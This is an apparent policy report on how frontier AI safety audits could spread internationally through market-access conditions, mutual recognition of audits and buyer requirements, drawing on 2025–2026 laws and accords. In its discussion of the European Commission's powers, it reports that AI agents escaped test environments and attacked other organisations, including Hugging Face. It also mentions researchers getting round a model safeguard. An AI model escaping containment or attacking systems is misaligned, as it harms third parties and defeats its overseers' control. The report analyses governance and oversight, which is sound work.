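# Trade conditions, mutual recognition and buyer requirements as routes to an international standard for frontier AI safety audits

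## What a frontier AI audit is, and which audits are required today

A frontier AI audit examines one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, or its developer's safety controls, against stated criteria. The auditor must be independent of the developer. "Frontier" covers whichever models lead the field at a given time and the systems that companies build on them, though lawmakers usually define it by the amount of computation used in training.

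No international body requires frontier AI safety audits, and national requirements differ considerably. A common practice might still spread without a world regulator, through routes already used in older industries. A government can allow a product into its market only if the product, or the country it comes from, meets a requirement. Governments can sign mutual recognition agreements, under which each accepts the other's test results or certificates, usually without adopting the other's rules. Customers, public purchasers and insurers can require audits even where no law does. If one of these routes worked well enough, audits would become a de facto standard, meaning that firms undergo them nearly everywhere although no single law requires them everywhere.

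### Who checks whom

The developer builds the model, and the regulator decides what developers must demonstrate and what happens to those that fail. The auditor examines the evidence and reports on it. An accreditation body confirms that the auditor, such as a laboratory or certifier, is competent. This matters a great deal for trade because it gives a regulator in another country some reason to believe a report from an auditor it doesn't know.

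Trade and product law calls all this conformity assessment. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, uses the international standards organisations' definition, which is a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. The requirements may come from a statute or a technical standard. The demonstration can also fail, so a company that says it "underwent" an audit may not have passed it.

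In a mature industry the chain runs like this:

1. A committee writes a standard, specific enough that two competent auditors looking at the same thing should reach the same verdict.
2. An accreditation body checks laboratories and certifiers against separate standards about how to do their work. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, and the accreditation body has a standard of its own to meet, ISO/IEC 17011.
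3. The accredited body examines the product and, if it passes, issues a certificate, which is a formal statement that the product meets the requirements.
4. A regulator or a buyer relies on the certificate. In EU law a product that meets an officially cited standard enjoys a presumption that it also meets the corresponding legal requirement.

Accreditors also check one another. CEN-CENELEC describe reciprocal agreements that one European association (EA) and two worldwide ones (ILAC and IAF) administer, and call these agreements binding under international law. Exporters should not count on that, because the parties are accreditation bodies. Their agreement that a Korean laboratory is as competent as a Portuguese one does not by itself oblige Portugal to admit anything the Korean laboratory has tested.

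Frontier AI has developers, a few specialist auditors and, in some places, a regulator, but it mostly lacks the links between them, such as detailed audit standards. The US standards institute NIST released a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of the bills below, calls it the only generally recognised one. This slightly overstates the gap, because ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets out a management system for AI that certifiers can audit. Neither the NIST framework nor the ISO standard specifies how much help with a pathogen is too much for a model to give, or how many attempts to break a safeguard make a fair test.

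The EU has the full chain for ordinary products and has been extending it to some "high-risk" AI systems, such as those built into medical devices that already need an outside certifier. For these systems, the standards and the national frameworks for conformity assessment were late. Recital 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, cites both delays as reasons why compliance had been more burdensome than expected. General-purpose models are outside this chain, and no accredited body has to certify one before it goes on sale in Europe.

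### A model, a company or a country

People use "AI audit" for examinations of quite different things, and a good result on one of them says little about the others.

An audit of a model examines what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. For example, the auditor may test whether the model can find and exploit a software flaw unaided, or how much effort it takes to get round its refusal of a dangerous request. The evidence is test results, so the auditor needs access to the model and enough running time to test it thoroughly. Ideally, the developer also supplies a version with the safeguards switched off, because a refusal can hide the capability being tested. The results go out of date quickly, because once the developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools, they no longer describe the system customers use.

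An audit of a company's safety controls uses evidence more like that of a financial audit: written procedures, access logs, incident records, interviews with staff, and a sample of past decisions. If the company promised to delay the release of any model that crossed a certain risk threshold, the auditor would check whether any model crossed it and whether the company then delayed the release. An audit of this kind can cover a whole year and several models. It establishes whether the company kept its promises, but not whether those promises were good enough.

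An audit can also examine a country's regulatory system. The examiner assesses whether a foreign regulator would catch a careless developer in its own country by reviewing the regulator's legal powers, staff, budget, inspection records and past penalties, and preferably by observing some of its inspections. Certifying the country instead of each firm or product is called jurisdictional certification, and nobody does it yet for frontier AI.

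### Accepting somebody else's check

How much does one country accept when it "recognises" another's audit? An electric kettle shows the range.

Suppose a factory in South Korea makes the kettle and wants to sell it in Canada. Canada might accept test results from a Korean laboratory. The laboratory measures the insulation and the temperature of the handle and sends the results to a Canadian certifier, who decides whether the kettle meets Canadian rules. The factory avoids paying for a second round of tests, but it still needs a Canadian certificate.

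Canada might go further and accept a Korean certificate. Canada would keep its own rules, but a Korean certifier would decide whether the kettle meets them and can ship.

Or Canada might find the Korean system equivalent. Korea's rules for kettles differ from Canada's in their details, but if Canadian officials conclude that they protect people equally well, any kettle that can lawfully be sold in Korea can be sold in Canada without having to meet Canadian rules.

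Each step requires more trust than the last, first in a laboratory's instruments, then in a certifier's judgement, and finally in another government's rules and inspectors. For AI, a European regulator could accept the logs and scores from an evaluation in London and draw its own conclusions. It could accept an American auditor's certificate that a developer meets European rules. Or it could decide that a developer in good standing under Illinois law needs nothing further. An argument for one of these concessions often doesn't support the next.

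### The duties in force or agreed by December 2026

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What comes under examination | Examiner | Start | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" (presumed above 10^25 training operations) | The model, including attempts to make it misbehave | The provider; the EU's AI Office may run its own evaluation | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
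| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Companies that sign it | The model and its safeguards | Independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | Published July 2025 | No penalty of its own; the company must show compliance with the Act some other way |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | The developer's safety practices and legal compliance | Independent third party, every year | Enacted 2026 | Breach of state law |
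| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers (above 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue) | No compulsory audit; the developer publishes its safety framework and discloses its use of outside assessors | Anyone the developer chooses | 1 January 2026 | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Nothing yet; working groups draft standards for auditors | None | Enacted 2026 | None for developers |
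| California AB 1405 | Auditors | The auditor's registration | State registry | Enacted 2026 | Without registration, nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No compulsory audit; a published safety framework, as in California | Anyone the developer chooses | 1 January 2027 | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
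| White House accord | Six companies that signed | The company's controls, monitoring and detection | Outside auditor of the company's choice | 29 September 2026 | None |
| Paris Call | Six states and ten companies that signed | The model, for misuse and loss of control | Qualified independent experts | 9 November 2026, without a timetable | None |

Illinois is the only jurisdiction in the table that requires an annual outside audit. According to the Transparency Coalition, SB 315 also sets rules for the auditor's access and for retaining and publishing the results, and the audit supports a wider duty to publish and update a catastrophic risk framework.

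The EU takes a different route and comes close to requiring independent audits. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but providers may do so in-house. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, also commit to using independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or unless they searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often while qualified evaluators are few. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, a power that advocates of market-access conditions emphasize.

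California took a different view of what to do first. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the thinking behind the state's SB 53.

 

Legislating early risks entrenching rules that do not work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it, and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. The same report credits SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. SB 53 itself does not require an outside auditor, so a developer can comply without one as long as it is truthful about that and follows its own framework.

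The two newer Californian laws take first steps towards overseeing AI auditors, which several states now call "independent verification organisations". SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups on standards and procedures for these organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors. A foreign regulator could use the register to identify auditors, but whether it could also use it to judge their competence will depend on the standards that the working groups produce. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Under HB 797, a legislative commission is studying how to license such auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

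### The White House accord

At federal level the United States has a one-page promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". (The name follows an executive order of the same day which, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported, directs the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. It commits each company to four layers of control:

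- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that somebody fixes what they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended;
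- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees to the repairs.

So the accord's auditor examines whether the company's own processes work, and might test a model as part of that.

The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence test, methodology or penalties, does not require the reports to be published, and is not supervised by any federal agency. The company picks its auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord states, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." It also presents the four layers as a source of confidence for customers as well as the public, which suggests that the signatories expect buyers to ask for assurance.

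An executive order of 2 June 2026 separately provides for voluntary federal review of frontier systems. This scheme is harder to assess because its framework was still secret three months later, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, President Macron gathered about fifty participants, some in person and some by video, and came away with the "Paris Call for AI safety and security". Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia, and four civil-society groups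 signed as well. (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the endorsers. Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting, but her country is not on the Canadian list.)

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build in a way to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories are to set up a common framework for evaluating models, drawing on an existing international network for AI measurement and evaluation. The evaluations are to focus on cyberattacks,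 on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control. Non-sensitive results are to go into a public repository in a standard format.

That repository is the closest any of these instruments comes to the first kind of recognition in the kettle example. If evaluators in Canada and Norway report the same measurements in the same format, each government can understand the other's results. But the reported commitments don't require any government to accept a foreign evaluation as satisfying its own law.

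The Call has no enforcement mechanism either. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French communiqué. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that it "will never work" without regulators to follow up, though he had nothing against the content.

Who has not signed the Paris Call may matter more than its wording. BetaKit noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. The US treasury secretary attended the meeting, but the list of participants in Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* included no official representative of the EU, the only prospective signatory that already has binding rules for these models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord.

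OpenAI must provide evaluations to the EU, disclosures to California and soon to New York, and an annual audit to Illinois. It has also promised the White House that it will use an outside auditor, and the signatories in Paris that it will give independent experts access. One capable firm could perhaps do most of this work in a single visit, but no agreement between governments makes its report count under more than one of these regimes. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the G7 leaders for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", according to the Associated Press story *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, as they have so far.

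## The case for making market access depend on certification

A government needs another country's consent to send inspectors into a developer's offices there, but it can decide what foreign companies may sell on its own territory. Supporters of market-access conditions want to use this control over sales to get audits done abroad. Trager, Harack and ten colleagues from universities, think tanks and Microsoft set out the fullest plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They count all AI as civilian except systems that a state builds for sensitive purposes, such as military use.

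Proponents worry about a race to the bottom. If one country makes its developers test carefully and another doesn't, developers in the second country may reach customers first, and the first country comes under pressure to relax its rules. With trade conditions in place, a developer from a lax country could still finish its system first, but it would be shut out of much of the world market.

### An organisation that certifies countries

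Under the plan, countries with leading AI industries first build their own regulators and help other countries build similar ones. A group of them then founds an International AI Organization (IAIO), which writes minimum standards with the national regulators.

Trager and colleagues leave the content of the standards fairly open, but they sketch one version with three licences. To train and release a model above a certain amount of computation, a developer would need a licence for the model and another for the company. The threshold could be, for example, 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU now presumes systemic risk. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would also need a licence, and they could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Before training began, the developer would tell its regulator about the data, hardware and procedures, and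 then either the developer or a third party would assess the model's risks.

Even the fullest proposal for trade conditions does not require an outside audit. The IAIO's members would have to add that requirement to the minimum standards, and they might not agree to do so.

The IAIO would next certify countries, judging both their laws and their regulators' ability to enforce them. A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies while keeping the power to punish them. This would spare it the expense of building a technical agency for perhaps one or two developers.

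Members would then bar AI products from their markets unless every country in the supply chain had a certificate. The plan would apply this condition to "any AI involved in product development", which includes products that contain no AI themselves. If engineers in Brazil designed a water pump with the help of a model trained in an uncertified country, members would have to turn the pump away even if Brazil were certified. To enforce this, customs officers would need to know which model the engineers had used. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that trade controls would have to develop further to cope with it.

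Members could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. A certificate would be necessary for getting these exports but would not guarantee them, because governments already restrict chip sales for other reasons. In existing export-control groups, when one member refuses a sale, the others agree not to fill the order themselves, and an AI group could copy that rule. (An appendix to the proposal argues that trade law permits both kinds of restriction, at least at first sight.)

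### Putting the bans into members' own law

Any such agreement has a free-rider problem. A country that bans another country's AI products loses a supplier and may suffer retaliation, while the gain in safety goes to everyone. Each government would therefore prefer to leave enforcement to others, and if they all do, the agreement will not be enforced.

The last step of the plan is meant to reverse this, so that governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the agreement rather than to enforce it. To get and keep a certificate, a country would have to write the import and export bans into its own law. If country A stopped making its developers test their models and the IAIO withdrew its certificate, country B's law would shut out A's AI products without a new decision by B's parliament. To keep buying from A, B would have to amend that law, which would put its own certificate at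 risk and with it B's access to every other member's market. B could safely exempt A only if most of the members agreed to do the same.

This seems right, but the ban is automatic only after the IAIO has withdrawn a certificate, and somebody still has to decide to withdraw it. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO might reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Other members would find those states' products the hardest to give up, and those states would presumably use their seats to prevent findings against themselves. Trager and colleagues do acknowledge that governing the IAIO is a difficult issue, because powerful countries want different things from AI regulation.

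Trager and colleagues admit two further drawbacks. Governments would need more political will to launch an agreement with compulsory bans than one that made them voluntary. And if a key state left, its exit might set off a cascade of others that left only the voluntary version, or nothing. If the United States gave up its certificate, for example, every remaining member's law would ban the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Quite a few parliaments would rather change the law, and each change would make the next easier because fewer members would be left to punish it.

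### Keeping company secrets at home

The IAIO would certify countries rather than inspect companies itself, in order to protect developers' trade secrets. To judge whether a model is safe, an inspector may have to learn how the developer trained it, including algorithms and settings that competitors would want, and an international inspectorate would employ people from rival countries. Trager and colleagues mention the belief that some states used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets, and they expect the same temptation with AI. Under their plan, an American agency would examine American developers, and the IAIO would examine the agency. They call the domestic regulator a "firewall" between the companies and the international body.

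The arrangement loses some credibility. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of a lift company and said that people would be less reassured by a notice that the building's owner had inspected the lift. A government that is proud of its AI industry, or relies on it for tax revenue, is in a similar position to the owner. The IAIO would have to identify a lenient regulator from its records and results, without seeing everything the regulator had seen.

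The firewall is also slightly imperfect, because the standards themselves can reveal secrets. Suppose an American company finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation. A licensing threshold of 10^24 operations would then be too high, and the IAIO ought to lower it. But an American official who explained why would reveal the discovery. The official could recommend a lower threshold without giving reasons, or brief a few trusted people in confidence, as governments do when they share intelligence with the IAEA. Trager and colleagues expect such measures to help but not to solve the problem.

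### What a developer stands to lose

The scheme relies on developers losing more money when they are shut out of a market than they would spend on certification. Whether they do depends mostly on how many countries take part, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, a fifth of it at home and the rest abroad. After paying for the computing power to serve its customers, it keeps 40%, or $8 billion. Certification would cost it $1.2 billion a year, including tests, extra staff and sales lost while new models wait for approval. For simplicity, assume the developer applies for the certificate itself and its home country stays outside the group.

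| Markets that require a certificate (invented figures) | Share of the developer's revenue | Yearly margin at stake | Margin minus cost of certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mid-sized market | 6% | $0.48 billion | −$0.72 billion |
| Several mid-sized markets | 14% | $1.12 billion | −$0.08 billion |
| The same markets and one very large one | 40% | $3.2 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| Most of the world | 80% | $6.4 billion | +$5.2 billion |

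The developer breaks even when the group accounts for 15% of its revenue ($1.2 billion divided by $8 billion). Below that, it is better off withdrawing, and the countries in the group lose the product without getting an audit. The very large market, with 26% of revenue, could have persuaded the developer to get certified without any other country's help. Countries that join once the developer is certified take hardly any risk, because it then has no reason to leave.

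If the very large market leaves when the group has reached 40%, the group falls to 14% and the developer gives up its certificate. If it leaves when the group has reached 80%, the group falls to 54%, with $4.32 billion still at stake, and the developer keeps its certificate. The exit of a key market therefore does the most damage while the group is new, when its members have also had the least time to get used to the rules.

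Withholding chips changes the sums too. If lacking a certificate also raised the developer's chip costs by $0.5 billion a year, $1.62 billion would be at stake, and the several mid-sized markets would be enough. A small group that included the chip makers could therefore achieve a lot.

A stricter standard would raise the break-even point. If the tests kept the developer's best model off the market for months and certification cost $4 billion, it would rise from 15% of revenue to 50%. A small group can probably get developers to accept a cheap audit, but it may need most of the world to join before they accept one that significantly delays a product.

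Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the developer could not apply for certification itself. It would have to persuade its government to seek certification or move its training to a certified country. A government has more to consider than one company's profit margin, including its own reluctance to be inspected, so the share needed to make a country seek certification could be well above 15%.

### A test for the American market

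A single large market can be enough to start with, and the United States is an obvious candidate. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed that the US set up a standards body for frontier models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the funding, and independent technical experts would sit on the board.

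The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as "frontier", and would exempt all others. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Hassabis writes that the framework "could apply" to models from any country, whether or not their developers publish the weights. He also hopes the American effort will lead to shared international standards.

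Under this plan, certification would depend on an examination of the model rather than of the developer's country, as Trager and colleagues propose. A developer in Shenzhen could pass the American test even if China had no AI regulator. That makes the plan much quicker to set up, since it needs no treaty or foreign legislation. But it gives China no reason to build a regulator, and it removes the firewall, because the developer would have to hand an unreleased model to an American body. TechCentral, a South African news site, noted that Hassabis had not explained how the body would get Chinese developers to submit their models, several of which are open-weight and cannot be recalled. It added that countries that use frontier AI without building it would have no say in a body that decided which models reached them.

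Hassabis was responding to events in June, when the US commerce secretary placed two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls after researchers at Amazon got round a safeguard. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious, but it had to switch both models off worldwide. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure, and that OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the new body running before the end of the year.

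For a while that looked possible. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all welcomed the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a federal agency that could block releases from the agency's first day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from late July, suggested that industry and the administration could soon converge on a body like FINRA.

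At a meeting on 3 December 2026, signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Access to the American market does not depend on the results of these audits. The executive order of June 2026 does not create such a condition either. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* points out that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

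Members of Congress have since drafted legislation for the compulsory stage. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by a Democratic and a Republican representative, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

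Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three more proposals, all of which would let the government block a dangerous model:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organisations for the testing.
- The FRONTIER Act would also use those organisations, but it would set no binding federal safety standards.
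- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them even internally. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. A draft that Senate negotiators discussed in September would have done so, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That could have ended the annual audit in Illinois, so which version Congress prefers matters for audits. The Democrats take control of Congress in January, but they are likely to have difficulty, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), partly because President Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

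Another bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would restrict trade without using certification. According to MeriTalk, it would keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Like the plan of Trager and colleagues, it would restrict products based on their supply chain. But the restriction depends on the developer's location, so a Chinese developer could not avoid it by passing an audit and would have no new reason to undergo one.

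### The European Commission's powers

The EU already has a market-access condition in force, and since August the European Commission has been able to enforce it with evaluations, restrictions and fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its powers cover any provider that sells in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Unlike Hassabis's test, the EU's condition lets a company put its model on sale without waiting for a pass, though the Commission may step in later if the company has not met its duties.

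That requires the Commission to notice. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, began with formal requests for information and sent the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

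Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon that the requests to the largest companies covered how they used outside experts to test their models. She described such testing as an obligation under the AI Act (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Only the Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, so her description was nearly right for them. If the Commission treats outside testing as the normal way to comply, companies that want to sell in Europe may come to regard an audit as compulsory, without any change to the law.

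In the first serious case for this kind of market rule, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments during the summer and attacked other organisations, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models on the market, not models under test. A Commission official replied, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's plans for a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

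A court may eventually have to decide whether the companies' lawyers are right. If they are, a condition on sales does nothing about a model that causes harm before anyone sells it. Hassabis's plan has the same gap, because developers would submit a model at most a month before release. Trager and colleagues would cover more of the period before release by requiring licences for training and for data centres. A country could then lose its certificate, and its developers could lose their export markets, over what happened inside a laboratory.

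By 4 December, the Commission had still only asked questions. Bloomberg reported that day that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. It said this could increase tension with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. For the developer in the example above, the maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, half of what it would pay each year for its certificate, so the main incentive to get certified would have to be the threat of losing the European market.

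## The case for recognising other countries' audits

In the example above, a country that accounted for 6% of a developer's revenue could not by itself make certification worthwhile for the developer. But the developer may already be paying for an audit in a larger market. If the smaller country accepts that audit, the developer pays almost nothing extra, and the country gets an audited product without threatening to exclude anyone from its market.

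Supporters of recognition expect audits to spread if one report can satisfy regulators in several countries. Joel Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, applies this idea to the EU's rules for general-purpose models. In his example, a frontier developer's compliance team is preparing its first safety report under the Code of Practice, and can write it either for Europe alone or in a form that regulators elsewhere can also interpret and accept. Christoph thinks the influence of the EU, which has 450 million consumers, depends less on its bans than on the cost of the second kind of report. If one such report costs less than a separate package for every country, firms will use it even in countries that never adopted the European rules.

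Recognition can't replace market-access conditions entirely, because somebody has to require the first audit. In Christoph's version, the EU requires it, and other countries benefit from an audit the developer needs anyway.

### What a foreign regulator needs to know

Suppose two evaluators each report that a model "could not complete a simulated attack on a company network". The first tried once, with an ordinary customer's access and the safeguards on. The second tried a hundred times over three weeks, with the safeguards off. The second result is much more reassuring, but a regulator in Canberra who receives only the quoted finding can't tell which test produced it.

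Christoph proposes that every evaluation report include a standard summary. It would state the version of the model, the evaluators' access to it, the methods they used to draw out its abilities, their statistical tests and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Canberra or Tokyo could then decide, without repeating the evaluation, whether it was good enough. Evaluators could still use different methods, which Christoph thinks is useful because one may reveal a risk that another misses.

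Christoph also wants incident reports to be shared between countries, since they show where an evaluation fell short. These reports matter even more to a country that relies on somebody else's audit. If a Japanese regulator had accepted a European audit of OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, it would have needed to learn quickly what the audit had covered and missed. When he wrote, the European Commission had a template for such reports but had not fully settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

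Christoph made four recommendations to the EU's AI Office, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and an international network of government AI institutes. He asked the AI Office to publish the format for the summary before enforcement began in August 2026. He also wanted the Commission to endorse minimum conditions for outside evaluators, building on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. He said a new evaluator should be able to get accredited within six months. His recommendation to CEN and CENELEC concerned the standards they are drafting, which are mainly for high-risk systems.

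### Forty-five agreements or one

If ten countries want to recognise one another's audits and each pair signs its own agreement, they need 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2). An eleventh country would have to negotiate ten more. With a multilateral agreement, the ten countries sign one text and the eleventh adds its signature. But all ten have to accept the same text, so the most reluctant country can hold up the others.

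A developer that sells in ten countries, each requiring an audit, needs ten audits without mutual recognition and one with it. The evaluators' time this saves is probably more important than the money. Suppose there are eight frontier developers and five qualified evaluation teams, and each team can do four thorough audits a year. Auditing every developer separately for each country would take 80 audits, but the teams can do only 20 a year. With full recognition, eight audits would be enough, and the teams would have time to audit every developer again.

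Christoph confirms that qualified evaluators are scarce. Recognising other countries' audits could free up their time and so make it harder for companies to use the Code of Practice's exception for those that find no qualified evaluator.

A second, independent audit would be worth having. If each audit has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If ten countries all rely on a single audit, any mistake in it affects all of them.

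Countries that have to accept each other's auditors may also end up relying on the most lenient one, because a developer can choose whichever auditor asks the fewest questions. The agreement would therefore need a way to check auditors and remove the bad ones, and governments would have to be willing to use it against each other's firms. Otherwise, the cheapest audits would spread whether or not they were credible.

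### What governments have agreed to so far

Governments already recognise one another's checks for medical devices, aircraft and IT products. For AI, the EU has at least written the idea into law. Recital 127 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, supports recognising a foreign certifier's results if the certifier meets the Act's requirements and the EU has concluded an agreement that provides for recognition. Under the same recital, the Commission should "actively explore" such agreements with other countries.

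As in the second step of the kettle example, a certifier in Seoul could check an AI system against European rules without the EU accepting Korean rules as equivalent.

The recital offers little to frontier developers because it concerns conformity assessment, which the Act requires for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. A foreign certifier therefore has no certificate to issue for a general-purpose model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a placeholder until technical standards exist, and says that European standards often take up to three years, or longer for subjects this technical.

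The lack of a formal certificate may make foreign audits easier to use. A developer could include a British evaluator's findings in its report to the AI Office, which could presumably weigh them like any other evidence without waiting for a treaty. But the developer would have no right to insist that the office accept them.

Meltzer (2023), in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, proposed that countries use trade agreements to commit to developing mutual recognition agreements for AI audits. He found early versions of this in the trade agreement between New Zealand and the United Kingdom and in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, founded by Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. Both include commitments to cooperate on AI in areas such as standards and mutual recognition, which is much weaker than a commitment to accept another country's audits.

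Few of the 24 countries compared in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* seem ready to go further. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the study for the World Internet Conference, using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, had "relatively stable arrangements" for recognising certification, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders, while 16 had such arrangements for setting and updating standards.

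The number of countries that recognise foreign AI certificates could be lower than seven, because the study's indicator combines recognition with disputes and enforcement. Part of the indicator is whether a country has signed the worldwide accreditation agreements, which don't oblige it to admit anything. But the number could be higher, because some arrangements may have no public record. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend starting with joint evaluations and gradually exploring recognition of the results.

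Some governments may not want recognition even if it saves money. Christoph accepts that his argument works best for countries that import AI. A country that hopes to build its own industry may prefer a domestic scheme, even an expensive one, because it gives local evaluators work and experience. This is a serious limit, since the countries that build frontier models have the most to teach a foreign regulator about them. Developers could still save a lot if importing countries alone accepted a common audit, but they would need further audits for the countries that refused it.

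### Would two countries get the same result?

A regulator has little reason to accept a foreign test if its own laboratory would get a different result. The best evidence on whether laboratories in different countries get the same result comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which Christoph addressed some of his recommendations. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, changed its name and mandate after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

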